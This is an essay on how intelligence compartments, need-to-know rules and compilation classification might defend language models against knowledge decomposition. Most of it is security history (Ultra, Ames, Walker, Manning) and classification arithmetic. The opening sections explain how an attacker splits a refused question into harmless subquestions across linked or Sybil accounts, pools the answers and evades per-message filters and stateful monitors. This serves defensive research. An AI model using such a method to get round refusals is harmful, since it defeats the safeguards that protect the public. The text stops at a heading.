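# Compartments and need-to-know as a defence against knowledge decomposition in language models

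## What compartments are meant to stop, and what knowledge decomposition is

Governments and companies use compartmentation to limit how much sensitive information any one person can give away. They divide the information so that each person holds only the part their work requires. *Knowledge decomposition* is a way to get information that a source tries to withhold, by splitting a question the source would refuse into smaller questions that it answers, then combining the answers. In recent work the source is usually a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to answer questions in ordinary language. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests, but experiments since 2024 have shown that an attacker can often get round the refusal by asking for the pieces separately. Governments have tried to keep pieces of sensitive information apart since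 at least the Second World War, so their methods are a natural place to look for a defence.

### Clearance, need-to-know and compartments

The vocabulary comes largely from the United States, where Executive Order 13526 (2009) sets the rules for classified information. Officials mark information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to whether its disclosure could cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage to national security. GAO (2025), the audit office of the US Congress, describes a *clearance* as vetting by which agencies decide whether someone is eligible for access to classified information.

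Besides eligibility, the order requires a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know before anyone can read classified information. *Need-to-know* is the rule that a person sees a piece of information only if their task requires it, whatever their clearance. According to the *need-to-know* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, an authorised holder of the information decides whether the person who wants it needs it. U.S. Army guidance tells holders to verify the clearance, the agreement and the need before they share anything, and warns that simply asking people whether they are cleared is not acceptable.

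Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues distinguished a loose form of need-to-know from a strict one in *NCSC Technical Report* 005, written in 1996 for the US National Computer Security Center. In the loose form, whoever physically controls a document uses their own judgement about who needs to see it. In the strict form, an agency sets up a *compartment*, a set of information open only to people specifically admitted to it. NIST calls this a "nonhierarchical grouping", meaning that compartments are not ranked, so a Top Secret clearance alone doesn't give access to any of them. Intelligence agencies name their compartments with codewords. The two forms also carry different penalties. Revealing classified information to someone outside the compartment can lead to prison, whereas an employee who shows it to a cleared colleague who doesn't need it risks dismissal or a lawsuit.

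Compartments are needed even when everyone has been vetted because of *aggregation*, which means collecting individually harmless items until the collection is sensitive. A clearance limits how sensitive each document may be, but not how many documents a person reads or which ones they read together. If clearance were the only barrier, everyone cleared to Top Secret could read every Top Secret file. There were 1.3 million such people in 2019, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Many People Have a Top Secret Security Clearance* (2022).

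Banks had a civilian version of the same problem. Ross Anderson, in the chapter *Multilateral Security* of his textbook *Security Engineering*, recalls that a private investigator who wanted someone's bank statements once had to corrupt an employee at that customer's branch. In the 1980s, banks put their branches online and typically let any teller look up any account. Tellers were presumably as honest as before, but because each had access to more accounts, an investigator now needed only one corrupt employee per bank.

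The case of Jack Teixeira, a Massachusetts Air National Guardsman who leaked classified documents on the chat platform Discord, shows the gap between clearance and need. He worked in IT, and Good Morning America reported that other airmen knew he was reading material beyond his duties. Military Times' *15 Air National Guardsmen disciplined in Discord server leak* (2023) reports that he discussed top-secret information he had no need to know at a briefing in late October 2022. Colleagues wrote memoranda about him, but nobody told security officials until January 2023, and then only in a much reduced version. The Air Force disciplined 15 people and, in a statement quoted by Defense One (2023), called clearance level and need-to-know "two fundamentally distinct concepts". The loose form of the rule failed here because it depended on people who did not act, although people who knew Teixeira and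 his job did notice him.

### Aggregation, inference and decomposition

The standard example of aggregation, which Ashby and colleagues repeat, is an intelligence agency's telephone book. The whole book is classified even though each entry is unclassified, perhaps because the full list would reveal how many people work at the agency and in which departments.

*Inference* means deducing a protected fact from permitted facts, often with outside knowledge. Anderson's chapter gives the example of a list of a patient's current medicines. The list doesn't include the diagnosis, but a reader who knows what the drugs are for can work out that the patient has HIV or depression.

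Aggregation and inference overlap, since most rules about collections exist to prevent somebody drawing a conclusion from them, but they call for different remedies. Limiting how many entries a person may copy protects a telephone book, but it doesn't protect a patient whose secret a reader can infer from a single line. Inference is also harder to foresee, because the custodian cannot list everything a reader might already know. In both cases, the reader has permission to see every item.

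Knowledge decomposition uses both aggregation and inference. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) gave the formal account of it for language models. The attacker has a model that won't refuse the question but lacks the knowledge to answer it, and wants an answer from a stronger model that would refuse. The attacker's model sends the stronger one innocuous subquestions, stores whatever in each reply bears on the goal, and can use what it has stored to write more subquestions. It then answers the original question from the stored information. Gathering the replies is aggregation, and the last step is usually inference.

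Glukhov and colleagues contrast decomposition with a jailbreak, in which the attacker tries to make the model produce a forbidden output and either succeeds or fails. A decomposer needs only permitted answers, and succeeds to the extent that those answers bring them closer to the forbidden knowledge. A filter that checks each answer for forbidden content may therefore find nothing to stop. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a harmless parallel in which someone building a robot asks separately about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. The questions are not rewordings of one another, and none of them needs to mention a robot.

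An agency that compartments a secret chooses how to divide it, and can make each part worth little alone. In knowledge decomposition, the attacker chooses the pieces instead, and looks for ones that many honest people also ask about.

### How a chat service is organised

A chat service runs on a model whose knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers that training produced. The weights stay fixed until the company retrains or replaces the model. Companies usually give every user the same weights, as Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026) point out in *No More, No Less*, and add instructions, filters and refusal rules around them. These additions can withhold an answer, but the knowledge behind it remains in the weights. According to *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026), language models also have no built-in way to recognise who is allowed to access the knowledge they use.

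A *session* is one conversation, in which the model works from the conversation's text and its own fixed knowledge. *Session isolation* means keeping the content of each session out of every other, which protects users' privacy, among other things. A new session therefore starts with the same model and no text from earlier sessions. An *account* groups one user's sessions under a login. Some services add an optional memory that carries material from earlier sessions into later ones, and Liao and colleagues describe such memory as an active direction in the design of these systems. Providers choose separately whether a safeguard also reads the memory.

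According to Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, most services judge only the current request. Others judge the conversation so far. A filter for single messages suits what *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) calls direct harm, where one message is harmful by itself. Decomposed requests call for a *stateful monitor*, a safeguard that judges a request together with earlier ones. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version in which the provider keeps a buffer of each user's past questions and answers under a stable account and blocks the user once enough evidence accumulates.

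That only works if each person uses a single account, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may rotate accounts. *Linked accounts* are accounts or sessions that the provider can tell belong together, for instance from their timing or network routing. *Sybil identities* are many accounts that appear to belong to different people but are run by one actor. *Clear Human Web* (2026) cites the computer scientist John Douceur's result that Sybil attacks are always possible without a central authority that certifies identities. But it is hard to set up an authority that every user in the world trusts, and demanding sensitive documents drives users away.

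*Pooling* means combining answers obtained through different people, sessions or accounts, where the source cannot observe it. Sun and colleagues therefore distinguish the requests that a service can link from the answers that end up with one party. These can differ because one person may hold a dozen accounts, and several unrelated people may look like one user.

Researchers score a safeguard on two measures. The *attack success rate* is the share of harmful tasks for which the attacker obtains every needed piece, so a safeguard can stop a task by withholding one necessary piece. The *benign denial rate* is the share of legitimate requests that the safeguard blocks. Researchers need both measures because a service that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless to legitimate users.

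The benign denial rate also depends heavily on which requests the researchers count. Sun and colleagues separate legitimate requests for the same pieces an attacker would need from all other traffic. If p is the share of legitimate requests that ask for such pieces, m the fraction of those that the safeguard blocks, and b the fraction of the rest that it blocks, then

overall denial = p × m + (1 − p) × b.

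Suppose one legitimate request in a thousand asks for such a piece, and the safeguard blocks half of these and one in a thousand of the other legitimate requests. The safeguard then blocks only about 0.15 per cent of legitimate requests overall, even though it blocks half of those that ask for a piece.

### One secret in three parts

Suppose a bakery has a secret recipe in three parts. Part A lists the ingredients, part B gives their proportions, and part C gives the times and temperatures. A rival can do little with one part but can bake the loaf with all three.

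The owner gives each part to a different clerk. She has checked their references, each has signed a confidentiality agreement, and no clerk has seen another's part. A rival who bribes one of them gets a third of the recipe. To get the rest, the rival must bribe the others or have the bribed clerk ask them for their parts, and each person approached might tell the owner.

Now suppose a public chat service has a model that learned the whole recipe in training. The provider has told it to refuse to give the recipe but to help with ordinary baking questions. A stranger opens three accounts under three names and uses one to ask for A, another for B and the third for C, phrasing each request as an ordinary baking question. The stranger then copies the answers onto one sheet.

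| | Three vetted clerks | One stranger with three accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows the parts? | Each clerk knows one; only the owner knows all three | The model holds all three and answers every account |
| Who can pool them? | The clerks, if all three cooperate | The stranger, alone |
| Who would notice? | Any clerk whom someone asks for a part, or the owner | The provider, if it can link the accounts and looks at them together |
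| Who could be punished? | Each clerk by name, with dismissal or a lawsuit | Three accounts, which the provider can close; it does not know the person behind them |

Noticing is harder for the provider than it looks in the table. Sun and colleagues use the same three letters to compare two situations. In the first, a single party collects the answers to A, B and C. In the second, three unrelated customers each want one answer for their own reasons. The requests, their order and the accounts they come from are identical in both, so a safeguard with no other information must treat both situations alike. Blocking the request for C would stop the stranger in the first situation, but it would also turn away an honest baker in the second.

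Punishment differs in timing as well as severity. Executive Order 13526 requires agencies to train everyone with access to classified information on the criminal, civil and administrative sanctions for failing to protect it, so they face the threat of punishment before they have done anything. By contrast, a stranger who loses an account may be able to open another.

The bakery's office differs from the chat service in several ways. In the office, the knowledge is divided and there are few readers. The owner has vetted them and knows their names, they can report one another, and they could lose their jobs. Which of these features protected the knowledge, and does a model open to the public have them?

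## Codeword compartments in US intelligence

According to Anderson in *Multilateral Security*, the best-documented codeword is Ultra, which protected British and American decrypts of German Enigma messages in the Second World War. The Allies cleared only the codebreakers and their support staff, Allied leaders, senior generals and hand-picked analysts. They kept anyone who had ever held an Ultra clearance away from places where the enemy might capture them. When a decrypt revealed a convoy, they sent a plane to "spot" it an hour or so before the attack, so that the Germans would think the plane had found it.

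*Ultra and the Walker Case*, by the US Navy captain Esmond Smith (1997), recounts that Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded Germany's U-boats, still did not know after the war that the British had been reading his messages. Later American compartments still used codewords but admitted far more people.

### How a compartment works

The agency that produces the information, called the originator, sets up the compartment and writes its rules. An internal study by the CIA (1977), *Critique of the Codeword Compartment in the CIA*, describes how people gain and lose access. Besides requiring the usual clearance and need-to-know, the originator may limit access by giving each outside agency a fixed number of places, called billets. A control officer briefs each approved candidate on the compartment, takes their oath of secrecy and records them as a member. Their badge then gets a letter showing their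 membership. When a member moves to other work, a debriefing ends their access and frees the billet.

The codeword also appears on every document. According to Electrospaces, a website that tracks US secrecy markings, a line at the top and bottom of each page gives the classification level, the compartment and any limits on distribution, in that order. For example, "TOP SECRET//COMINT//NOFORN" marks Top Secret communications intelligence (information from intercepted messages) that staff may not release to foreigners. Staff must store and handle compartmented documents in specially secured rooms.

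Originators keep some control over a document after another agency receives it. The marking ORCON ("originator controlled") means that recipients need the originator's permission before they pass the information on. Electrospaces notes that ORCON is compulsory for Gamma, a compartment for highly sensitive intercepts. Originators can also hold back part of what they know. In the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, sometimes gave CIA analysts a summary or paraphrase of a message instead of the full text.

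### The lattice model

In the early 1970s, computer scientists turned these rules into a mathematical form that a computer could enforce, now called the *lattice model*. Every document and every reader has a label (L, C), where L is a classification level and C is a set of codewords. The central rule is *dominance*:

(L₁, C₁) dominates (L₂, C₂) if L₁ ≥ L₂ and C₁ contains every codeword in C₂.

A person may read a document only if their label dominates the document's, meaning that their level is at least as high and they hold every codeword on the document.

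Anderson's example has an analyst who draws on two sources. One has the label (Secret, {Desert Storm}) and the other (Top Secret, {Umbra}). The analyst's own report inherits the higher of the two levels and all of the codewords:

(max(L₁, L₂), C₁ ∪ C₂) = (Top Secret, {Desert Storm, Umbra}).

This is the lowest label that dominates both sources. Four readers would have the following access:

| Reader's label | Desert Storm source | Umbra source | Combined report |
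|---|---|---|---|
| (Top Secret, {}) | No | No | No |
| (Secret, {Desert Storm}) | Yes | No | No |
| (Top Secret, {Umbra}) | No | Yes | No |
| (Top Secret, {Desert Storm, Umbra}) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The reader in the top row has the highest clearance but can't open even the Secret source. When neither of two labels dominates the other, as with (Top Secret, {}) and (Secret, {Desert Storm}), information should not flow between them in either direction.

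Every combination of codewords forms a separate compartment. With n codewords there are 2ⁿ possible combinations, so 20 codewords allow more than a million compartments. This probably explains why published counts differ so much. Electrospaces estimates that US intelligence has between 100 and 300 compartments and subcompartments, while Anderson, who counts combinations, writes that some agencies have over a million active ones.

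A rule that only restricts reading isn't enough on a computer, because a malicious program running with a user's permissions could read a compartmented file and copy its contents into a file with a lower label. The full model therefore also stops information from moving to a label that doesn't dominate the label of its source. The Pentagon's worldwide command and control system lacked this second rule, and a demonstration that such programs could attack it caused alarm. Until the Pentagon fixed this, it had to clear every user for the most sensitive data in the machine.

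Some systems raise the classification level when data are combined. Saudi Arabia's system for managing the Hajj, the annual pilgrimage to Mecca, classifies visa records and lists of government guests as Confidential but the two combined as Secret. Intelligence agencies often create another compartment instead, because their users already hold the highest clearance and the owners of the data don't want a level at which somebody can see everything.

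The model controls documents but not conversation. The two people in the middle rows of the table could meet for lunch. Neither may read the combined report, but together they know what is in both sources, and only their training and fear of punishment stop them from pooling it. The person in the bottom row can combine the sources alone, so how much one person can assemble depends on how many codewords that person has.

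### Pearl Harbor and the CIA's critique

Compartments also stop honest people from putting the pieces together. The CIA's 1977 study traced this problem to the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. American codebreakers were reading Japanese messages, but an Army and Navy agreement of June 1941 named only nine people to receive the decrypts, mostly top civilian and military officials. The commanders in Hawaii did not get them regularly. Nobody combined the decrypts into a meaningful picture or compared them with other sources. According to the study, this mishandling of compartmented intelligence did much to cause the disaster.

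Thirty-five years later the readership was far larger. The CIA had given 86 per cent of its employees access to communications intelligence and 60 per cent access to Talent-Keyhole, the compartment for pictures from satellites and reconnaissance aircraft. In 1975, one of its offices distributed 444,870 compartmented reports and 98,551 without a codeword. Probably half of the agency's working hours involved compartmented intelligence.

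The study used questionnaires from 163 employees and interviews with officers in every directorate to examine whether compartments hindered work. The respondents were not a random sample, but they matched the agency's mix of directorates, jobs, grades and lengths of service. Among them, 131 belonged to at least one compartment and 78 to more than two. Seventy-three per cent said that nobody had denied them codeword information and they received it regularly when they needed it. From the survey, its author concluded that compartments were not a serious problem for the CIA.

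That figure probably makes the system look better than it was, because people could report a refusal only if they knew there was something to ask for. The study describes analysts who could have used satellite photographs but never requested them because they didn't know the photographs were available. It was also hard to find anyone with access to all the compartments, or who even knew of them all.

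The interviews also revealed problems with how agencies had organised their compartments, which were built around collection methods so that a spy in one could not expose the others. Facts about one subject, such as a new missile, could therefore be spread across an intercept compartment, a satellite compartment and ordinary files, each requiring separate approval. Information about lasers went unnoticed in the agencies' files until someone made a concerted effort to find it.

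The rules were also written as if people either collected intelligence or read the finished product, but analysts did something in between. Suppose a human source reports a new missile and a satellite photograph is inconclusive because of the angle of the sun. The analyst doesn't need to know how the satellite works, only that they can ask for another picture at a different time of day. The rules often restricted such facts to collectors.

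A military analyst quoted in the study thought such gaps caused only minor mistakes on ordinary days but could be disastrous when an enemy was preparing a surprise. The study's example is the USS *Pueblo*, an intelligence ship that North Korea seized in 1968. Most analysts did not know the ship was there, so they had little reason to warn anyone about unusual North Korean naval movements. The study also suggests that compartments contributed to every intelligence failure since Pearl Harbor. That claim is hard to test, because after a failure someone can nearly always find a relevant fact that the right person had not seen.

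Agencies could take information out of a compartment by *sanitising* it, which means deleting or disguising whatever would reveal the source. By one estimate, this removed between a quarter and a third of the original. Two experienced analysts said that, under deadline and with little guidance, they quickly cut everything that looked sensitive.

Some of the restrictions didn't improve security. The Navy allotted the CIA so few billets in some compartments that managers briefed people in and debriefed them again to make room for others. Debriefing ends a person's access but doesn't erase what they know, so this rotation increased the number of people who knew the material, which the limit was meant to keep small. Other employees, described in the study as "collectors of clearances", treated badge letters as a mark of status. Many believed that admission entitled them to everything inside a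 compartment. However, the author thought that few employees would dare take codeword material home, even among those who took home other classified papers.

Overall, the study found that broad access had "apparently not caused significant security problems" at the CIA, though one of the agency's officers began selling its secrets eight years later.

### Aldrich Ames

In September 1983 the CIA made Aldrich Ames, who had joined in 1962, head of counterintelligence for its Soviet operations. His job was to check whether the CIA's Soviet agents were genuine and whether the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, had discovered them. He could not have done this with access to only a few operations. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994), the post put him in a position to reach every CIA operation involving Soviet intelligence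 officers worldwide.

Ames offered his services to the KGB in April 1985. On 13 June he handed over documents that identified more than ten of the CIA's and FBI's most important Soviet sources. He had carried five to seven pounds of paper out of headquarters in plastic bags. He admitted to betraying more than 100 operations, and ten of the sources he exposed were executed.

Ames's job covered nearly all of the CIA's Soviet operations, whereas Edward Lee Howard, who betrayed the agency at about the same time, could reveal only those he had learned about. The CIA had briefed Howard on certain operations in the Soviet Union to prepare him for a post in Moscow, then dismissed him in 1983. He sold what he knew to the KGB. Fewer than half of the more than 20 operations that the Soviets broke up in this period could plausibly be traced to him. CIA analysts concluded that he had not known of any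 of the three valuable agents whose arrests came to light in the autumn of 1985.

In January 1986 the CIA's Soviet division sharply cut the number of people who could see new cases, and the new agents appeared to survive. Ames had left his counterintelligence job in the division the previous October to learn Italian for a posting in Rome, so the agents may have survived because of the tighter rules, his absence, or both. Some officers concluded from their survival that the problem had gone away, and the search for its cause lost urgency.

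Few checks kept Ames from information he did not need. In the late 1970s the CIA had introduced random searches of people leaving its buildings, but soon dropped them because they were inconvenient. Many of the papers he took were untracked copies. Colleagues in Rome noticed that he asked about matters outside his work, but none recorded it. The CIA moved him to its counternarcotics centre in 1991, partly because it suspected him. His computer there still gave him access to a large amount of classified material unrelated to drugs. In November 1993, three months before his arrest, an upgrade let him copy that material to disks.

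Vetting did not stop Ames either. He passed lie-detector tests in 1986 and 1991. Before the second test, the CIA had reports of his unexplained wealth, including a $540,000 house bought with cash, but the examiners did not have the full information.

Investigators could have started by listing everyone who had known about the lost cases, but they did not do so systematically until 1991. That August they picked out 29 employees for closer scrutiny, with Ames at the top of the list. A year later they found that his bank deposits matched the dates of his authorised meetings with a Soviet official in 1985. They could have obtained the same records in 1986. The FBI found a note to his Russian handlers in his household rubbish in September 1993 and arrested him in February 1994. A court sentenced him to life in prison.

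Secrecy inside the CIA slowed the hunt for Ames, as it had hindered the analysts of 1941. The one security investigator assigned to the case got little help because so few people were allowed to know about it, and senior managers at the counternarcotics centre did not learn until 1993 that Ames was under suspicion. The CIA Inspector General concluded that excessive compartmentation had widened a gap between the agency's counterintelligence centre and its security office, which held different parts of the evidence.

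### John Walker and the fleet's keys

Ames belonged to too many compartments. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, did more damage than his position would suggest because the Navy could not keep its compartments separate.

Ships encipher their radio messages with machines whose settings change regularly. A *key list* gives the settings for a period, and anyone with the right list and the same type of machine can read the messages. The Navy tried to give different groups of ships different keys, so that losing one set would expose only part of the fleet's messages. But it might send any ship anywhere without notice, and a ship that arrived without the local keys could not communicate. According to Anderson, all of the Navy's roughly 800 ships ended up with the same keys. The radio room on one ship could therefore read messages meant for many others.

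In October 1967 Walker copied a key list at the Atlantic submarine headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia, and took it to the Soviet embassy in Washington. U.S. Naval Institute's *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2010) describes how he then supplied the KGB for years, using his status as an official courier to carry papers to his room, where he photographed them. The Soviets probably also got a working cipher machine from the *Pueblo*, three months after Walker's first visit. A KGB officer who defected in 1985 told the FBI that Walker's material had enabled the Soviets to decipher over a million messages. Smith thinks that many were months old when the Soviets read them, and that the greatest harm came from what the Soviet navy learned from them about American technology and tactics.

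Walker had a Top Secret cryptographic clearance and had passed a psychological evaluation for work around nuclear weapons. When his clearance came up for renewal, he forged the papers. His own access ended when he retired from the Navy in 1976, but he kept collecting secrets for his spy ring through recruits who had access. They included his friend Jerry Whitworth, also a Navy radioman, and later his son Michael, who copied more than 1,500 documents on an aircraft carrier.

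Smith argues that the existing procedures for handling keys and vetting people would have been adequate if everyone had followed them. Laura Heath, an Army major who wrote a master's thesis on the case, disagrees. She studied the system that broadcast orders to the fleet between 1967 and 1975, and concludes that its design made a rogue insider effectively impossible to prevent or detect, because far too many people had access to the keys and the audits could not detect illicit copying even in theory. Schneier (2009) reprints her abstract in *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System*.

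Heath is more convincing on detection, because a person who photographs a key list puts the original back, so a later count finds nothing missing. Smith's point applies better to vetting, since a proper check with the issuing office might have exposed the forged renewal.

The Navy did see signs of a leak. Soviet ships kept turning up at the right place and time to watch American exercises. But investigators usually blamed careless talk or predictable movements, and replacing the cipher systems worldwide would have been enormously expensive. Smith compares the investigators with the Germans who trusted Enigma because they wanted to believe it was secure.

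Walker's former wife, Barbara, reported him to the FBI in November 1984, but the agent who interviewed her noticed that she had been drinking and marked her report as needing no follow-up. A supervisor found it a month later in a routine check of inactive files and forwarded it to Norfolk. The FBI arrested Walker in May 1985. He received a life sentence, his son 25 years and Whitworth 365 years.

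As part of the government's response, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger ordered a 10 per cent cut in the number of people cleared to see secret information, then 4.3 million, according to a press report from the time, *Navy Says Fleet Code Breached*. The reduction did not last, and by 2012 almost five million people in the United States had a clearance, Electrospaces reports.

### Wider sharing after 2001

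The attacks of 11 September 2001 revived the complaint about Pearl Harbor. The commission that investigated the attacks found that agencies had held pieces of relevant information without combining them, and urged the government to share more. According to Anderson, one resulting difficulty is that a search across several agencies' databases can return results with many different codewords, and any office that gathered all of those results would in effect hold every clearance. Agencies therefore began to attach the user's own clearance to each search.

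Much other material had no codeword. The State Department had made many of its diplomatic cables available on a military network for information classified up to Secret, where Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, could read them. In 2010 she gave WikiLeaks about 250,000 cables, along with hundreds of thousands of military reports from Iraq and Afghanistan. In the lattice model, a document labelled (Secret, {}) is open to everyone with a Secret clearance or higher. Only a separate judgement about need-to-know could have narrowed the readership. Manning's work concerned Iraq, but no such judgement stopped her from copying cables from embassies all over the world.

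Manning was caught because she described the leak online to Adrian Lamo, a former hacker, and he reported her, not because of a check on what she read. A court-martial sentenced her to 35 years in prison, and President Obama later commuted the sentence.

Codewords may not protect intelligence from the people who maintain the systems that carry it. An IT worker may need to keep a network of compartmented intelligence running without needing to read the reports on it. Jack Teixeira, the Air National Guardsman who leaked documents on Discord, had such a job and read the reports anyway. The FBI arrested him only in April 2023, after the documents had spread beyond his Discord group, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison in 2024.

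### What the compartments depended on

Dividing the information limited what Howard could betray. It did much less against Ames, whose work crossed the divisions, or Walker, whose keys opened other people's messages. Even where the divisions hold, they limit only how much one traitor can give away. The chance that there is a traitor at all depends on the number of readers. If each of N readers independently has a probability q of leaking, the probability that at least one does is

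1 − (1 − q)ᴺ.

If q is one in 10,000, the chance of a leak is about 0.09 per cent with the nine recipients of 1941 and about 63 per cent with 10,000 readers. Better vetting lowers q, but Ames and Walker both passed their tests, so an agency can't assume that q is zero.

The KGB protected its knowledge of Walker by letting only a handful of its officers deal with the case. The defector who described it in 1985 had learned of it only because his superiors wanted him to find out how Walker had been caught. The secret lasted more than 17 years and came out through Walker's family.

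Punishment may also lower q, but its effect is difficult to observe because people who decide against spying leave no case to study. Ames offers a little evidence, since he later said that he might not have started in 1985 if he had known that a lie-detector test was due the following year. He passed that test, so the threat of it might have deterred him even though the test itself failed to catch him.

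Records of access matter most after a leak. In 1977 the CIA had no central record of which compartments each employee belonged to, and the study recommended creating one. In 1994 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence was still asking the clandestine service to keep a detailed, automated record of the access it had granted. The committee also wanted employees to report any colleague who tried to get classified information without an apparent reason. A colleague may notice that a question doesn't fit the asker's job, which a list of codewords can't show.

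The investigators who finally identified Ames relied on knowing who could have betrayed the lost agents. They could narrow the search to 29 people because the CIA had hired everyone on the list and could look into their finances, travel and past assignments.

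## Classifying a collection of unclassified facts

Compartments restrict information that an agency already treats as secret. An intelligence agency's telephone book poses a different problem because each entry is unclassified. Officials can classify the book as a whole and leave its entries unclassified, or they can classify some of the entries too. American agencies have argued about which to do since the 1950s. Much of the argument is about whether an adversary could compile the collection without the government's help.

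### The compilation rule

Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify a collection of items while leaving each item unclassified. The order was still in force in August 2026, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), by the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the classification system. Section 1.7(e) of the order, as ISOO publishes it, sets two conditions. The items together must reveal an "additional association or relationship" that none of them reveals alone, and that relationship must itself qualify for classification. An official must therefore be able to describe the damage that disclosing the relationship would cause. If there is significant doubt, the order forbids classification.

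Suppose the titles of a hundred military research projects are each harmless, but the full list shows which kind of weapon the government is now spending most on. An official could classify the list because it reveals that trend, but could not classify a list that only saved readers the work of looking up the titles.

In July 2008 the Chief of Naval Operations told the Navy's classifiers to consider this kind of classification when they updated their guides, because the Navy's networks held so much data. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that reported the instructions, called the practice disputed and open to misuse because it depends even more on subjective judgement than ordinary classification does.

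### The keystone principle

The Department of Energy, which controls information about nuclear weapons, starts instead from the *keystone principle*, under which nobody may divide classified information so that every part, including the context, is unclassified. Quist (1991), in *Classification of Compilations of Information*, compares this to cutting a classified photograph into puzzle pieces. At least one key piece has to stay secret, or anyone could put the photograph back together. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a predecessor of the department, gave its classifiers much the same rule in 1958.

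Arvin Quist, a classification officer at the department's Oak Ridge site, concluded that a compilation made up entirely of unclassified items should be unclassified too. An adversary who can freely obtain each item can compile them independently, so classifying the compilation costs money without protecting anything. It also makes people take classification less seriously. When a compilation does reveal a secret, Quist thinks someone mistakenly left a key item unclassified earlier, and that the remedy is to classify that item.

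He applies this only to lists that a clerk could compile without knowing the subject. Someone who picks out the reliable figures from many published ones has added expert judgement, and officials should assess that judgement like any other new information.

Completeness is harder to fit into Quist's scheme. Someone who collects telephone entries one at a time doesn't know when they have them all, whereas someone with the agency's own directory knows there are no others. Quist quotes Nuclear Regulatory Commission guidance that addresses this by allowing officials to classify the fact that a compilation is complete for its purpose.

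The Department of Energy does not rely on the keystone principle alone, and may never have. Its current rules, in *Classifying and Declassifying Matter Containing RD, FRD, or TFNI* (eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations), allow classification when the "selection, arrangement, or completeness" of many unclassified pieces adds enough value. A classifier needs a guide that covers the case or a decision from a senior official. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) already had a section on classification by compilation.

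### Adding up the damage

Quist supports his rule with arithmetic based on the damage that defines each level of classification. He gives a Confidential item a damage of 1 on an arbitrary scale. An unclassified item has a damage of 0 by definition, so the total for any number of unclassified items is also 0.

This fails when the harm comes only from the complete set. Take the three parts of the bakery's recipe, A, B and C, and let D be the damage that a rival can do with a given set of them. Suppose that D is 0 for any one part or any two, and 1 for all three. Then

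D(A) + D(B) + D(C) = 0, but D(A, B, C) = 1.

Adding the three zeros gives the wrong answer because it treats the damage from each part as fixed, whatever else the rival knows.

Quist has a way out of this, although he doesn't connect it with the arithmetic. In a later version of *Classification of Compilations of Information*, he tells classifiers to assume that every reader is an expert who knows all the related information already released as unclassified. The damage from an item is then whatever it adds to the items that are already out:

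D(A, B, C) = D(A) + [D(A, B) − D(A)] + [D(A, B, C) − D(A, B)] = 0 + 0 + 1.

All the damage comes from releasing the last part, and a classifier who followed Quist's instruction would withhold it. His rule then holds only because a part has been withheld.

That takes a lot of foresight. The person who decides about C must know that A and B are public and that the three belong together, and different offices may have released them years apart. Mistakes are also hard to reverse. Under Executive Order 13526, an agency can reclassify information it has declassified and released, but only if the agency's head approves this in writing, document by document, and the agency can reasonably recover the information without drawing attention to it. Once all three parts are public, the only step left may be to classify the collection, which keeps the government from releasing a finished list but doesn't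 prevent others from compiling one.

Quist concedes one exception, for officials who weigh the risk of each release against its benefit. Suppose ten documents each carry a risk of 1, and releasing one or all of them would bring the public the same benefit, worth 2. Releasing one is worthwhile, but releasing all ten means a risk of 10 for a benefit of 2.

### Missile silos and shipping records

A 1982 article that Quist cites describes a hypothetical case in which the location of one American missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are classified. Its author asked how the locations of 23, 498 or 499 silos would be classified.

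Suppose an agency makes any list of k or more silo locations secret. Open lists can then hold up to k − 1 locations each, and a reader needs 500 ÷ (k − 1) of them, rounded up, to cover all 500 silos.

| A list becomes secret at | Most locations on an open list | Open lists needed for all 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 locations | 499 | 2 |
| 251 locations | 250 | 2 |
| 23 locations | 22 | 23 |
| 2 locations | 1 | 500 |

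A lower threshold makes collecting slower, but no threshold prevents it as long as each location is open.

A vague threshold forces people applying a classification guide to make decisions that only more senior classifiers have the authority to make. For example, some guides for secure communications equipment left individual inventory reports unclassified but classified any "substantially complete" list of the equipment at a facility. Quist asks whether that means 75, 85, 95 or 99 per cent, and whoever applies such a guide has to pick a figure.

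The AEC had dealt with a similar problem in 1959. A single production or shipping record covered such a small quantity or short period that staff treated it as unclassified or nearly so, but enough of these records together would reveal totals that deserved a higher classification. The AEC told its classifiers to give that higher classification to enough individual records that nobody could collect enough of the rest to reveal the totals.

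If there are n records and any m of them give the total away, the AEC must classify at least

n − m + 1

of them. With twelve monthly shipping records, any nine of which are enough for a good estimate, it must classify four and can leave eight open. If shipments hardly vary from month to month, however, one record multiplied by twelve gives a fair estimate, so m is 1 and all twelve must be secret. For the silos, if any 400 locations were enough to plan an attack, the government would have to hide 101 of them. It would have little reason to choose one silo over another, and anyone with an innocent use for the hidden locations would lose them too.

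A collection of classified items may also need a higher classification than each item has separately. Quist assigns a Secret item 100 times the damage of a Confidential one, so 100 different Confidential items should together count as Secret. He thinks the rule is sound in theory but would be very hard to apply. An employee cleared only for Confidential material might read one report with 60 items and another with 50 different ones, and would then know Secret information without having opened a Secret document. To prevent this, the security office would have to track everything each employee had read.

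In 1950 the AEC told a contractor to give files of Secret documents Top Secret protection if their contents together allowed an accurate estimate of Top Secret information. Quist considers this improper. But the documents were already under guard, so stronger protection would at least have hindered a thief who wanted a whole file, though it would not have stopped an employee with permission to read the documents one by one from making the same estimate.

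### Report titles and the courts

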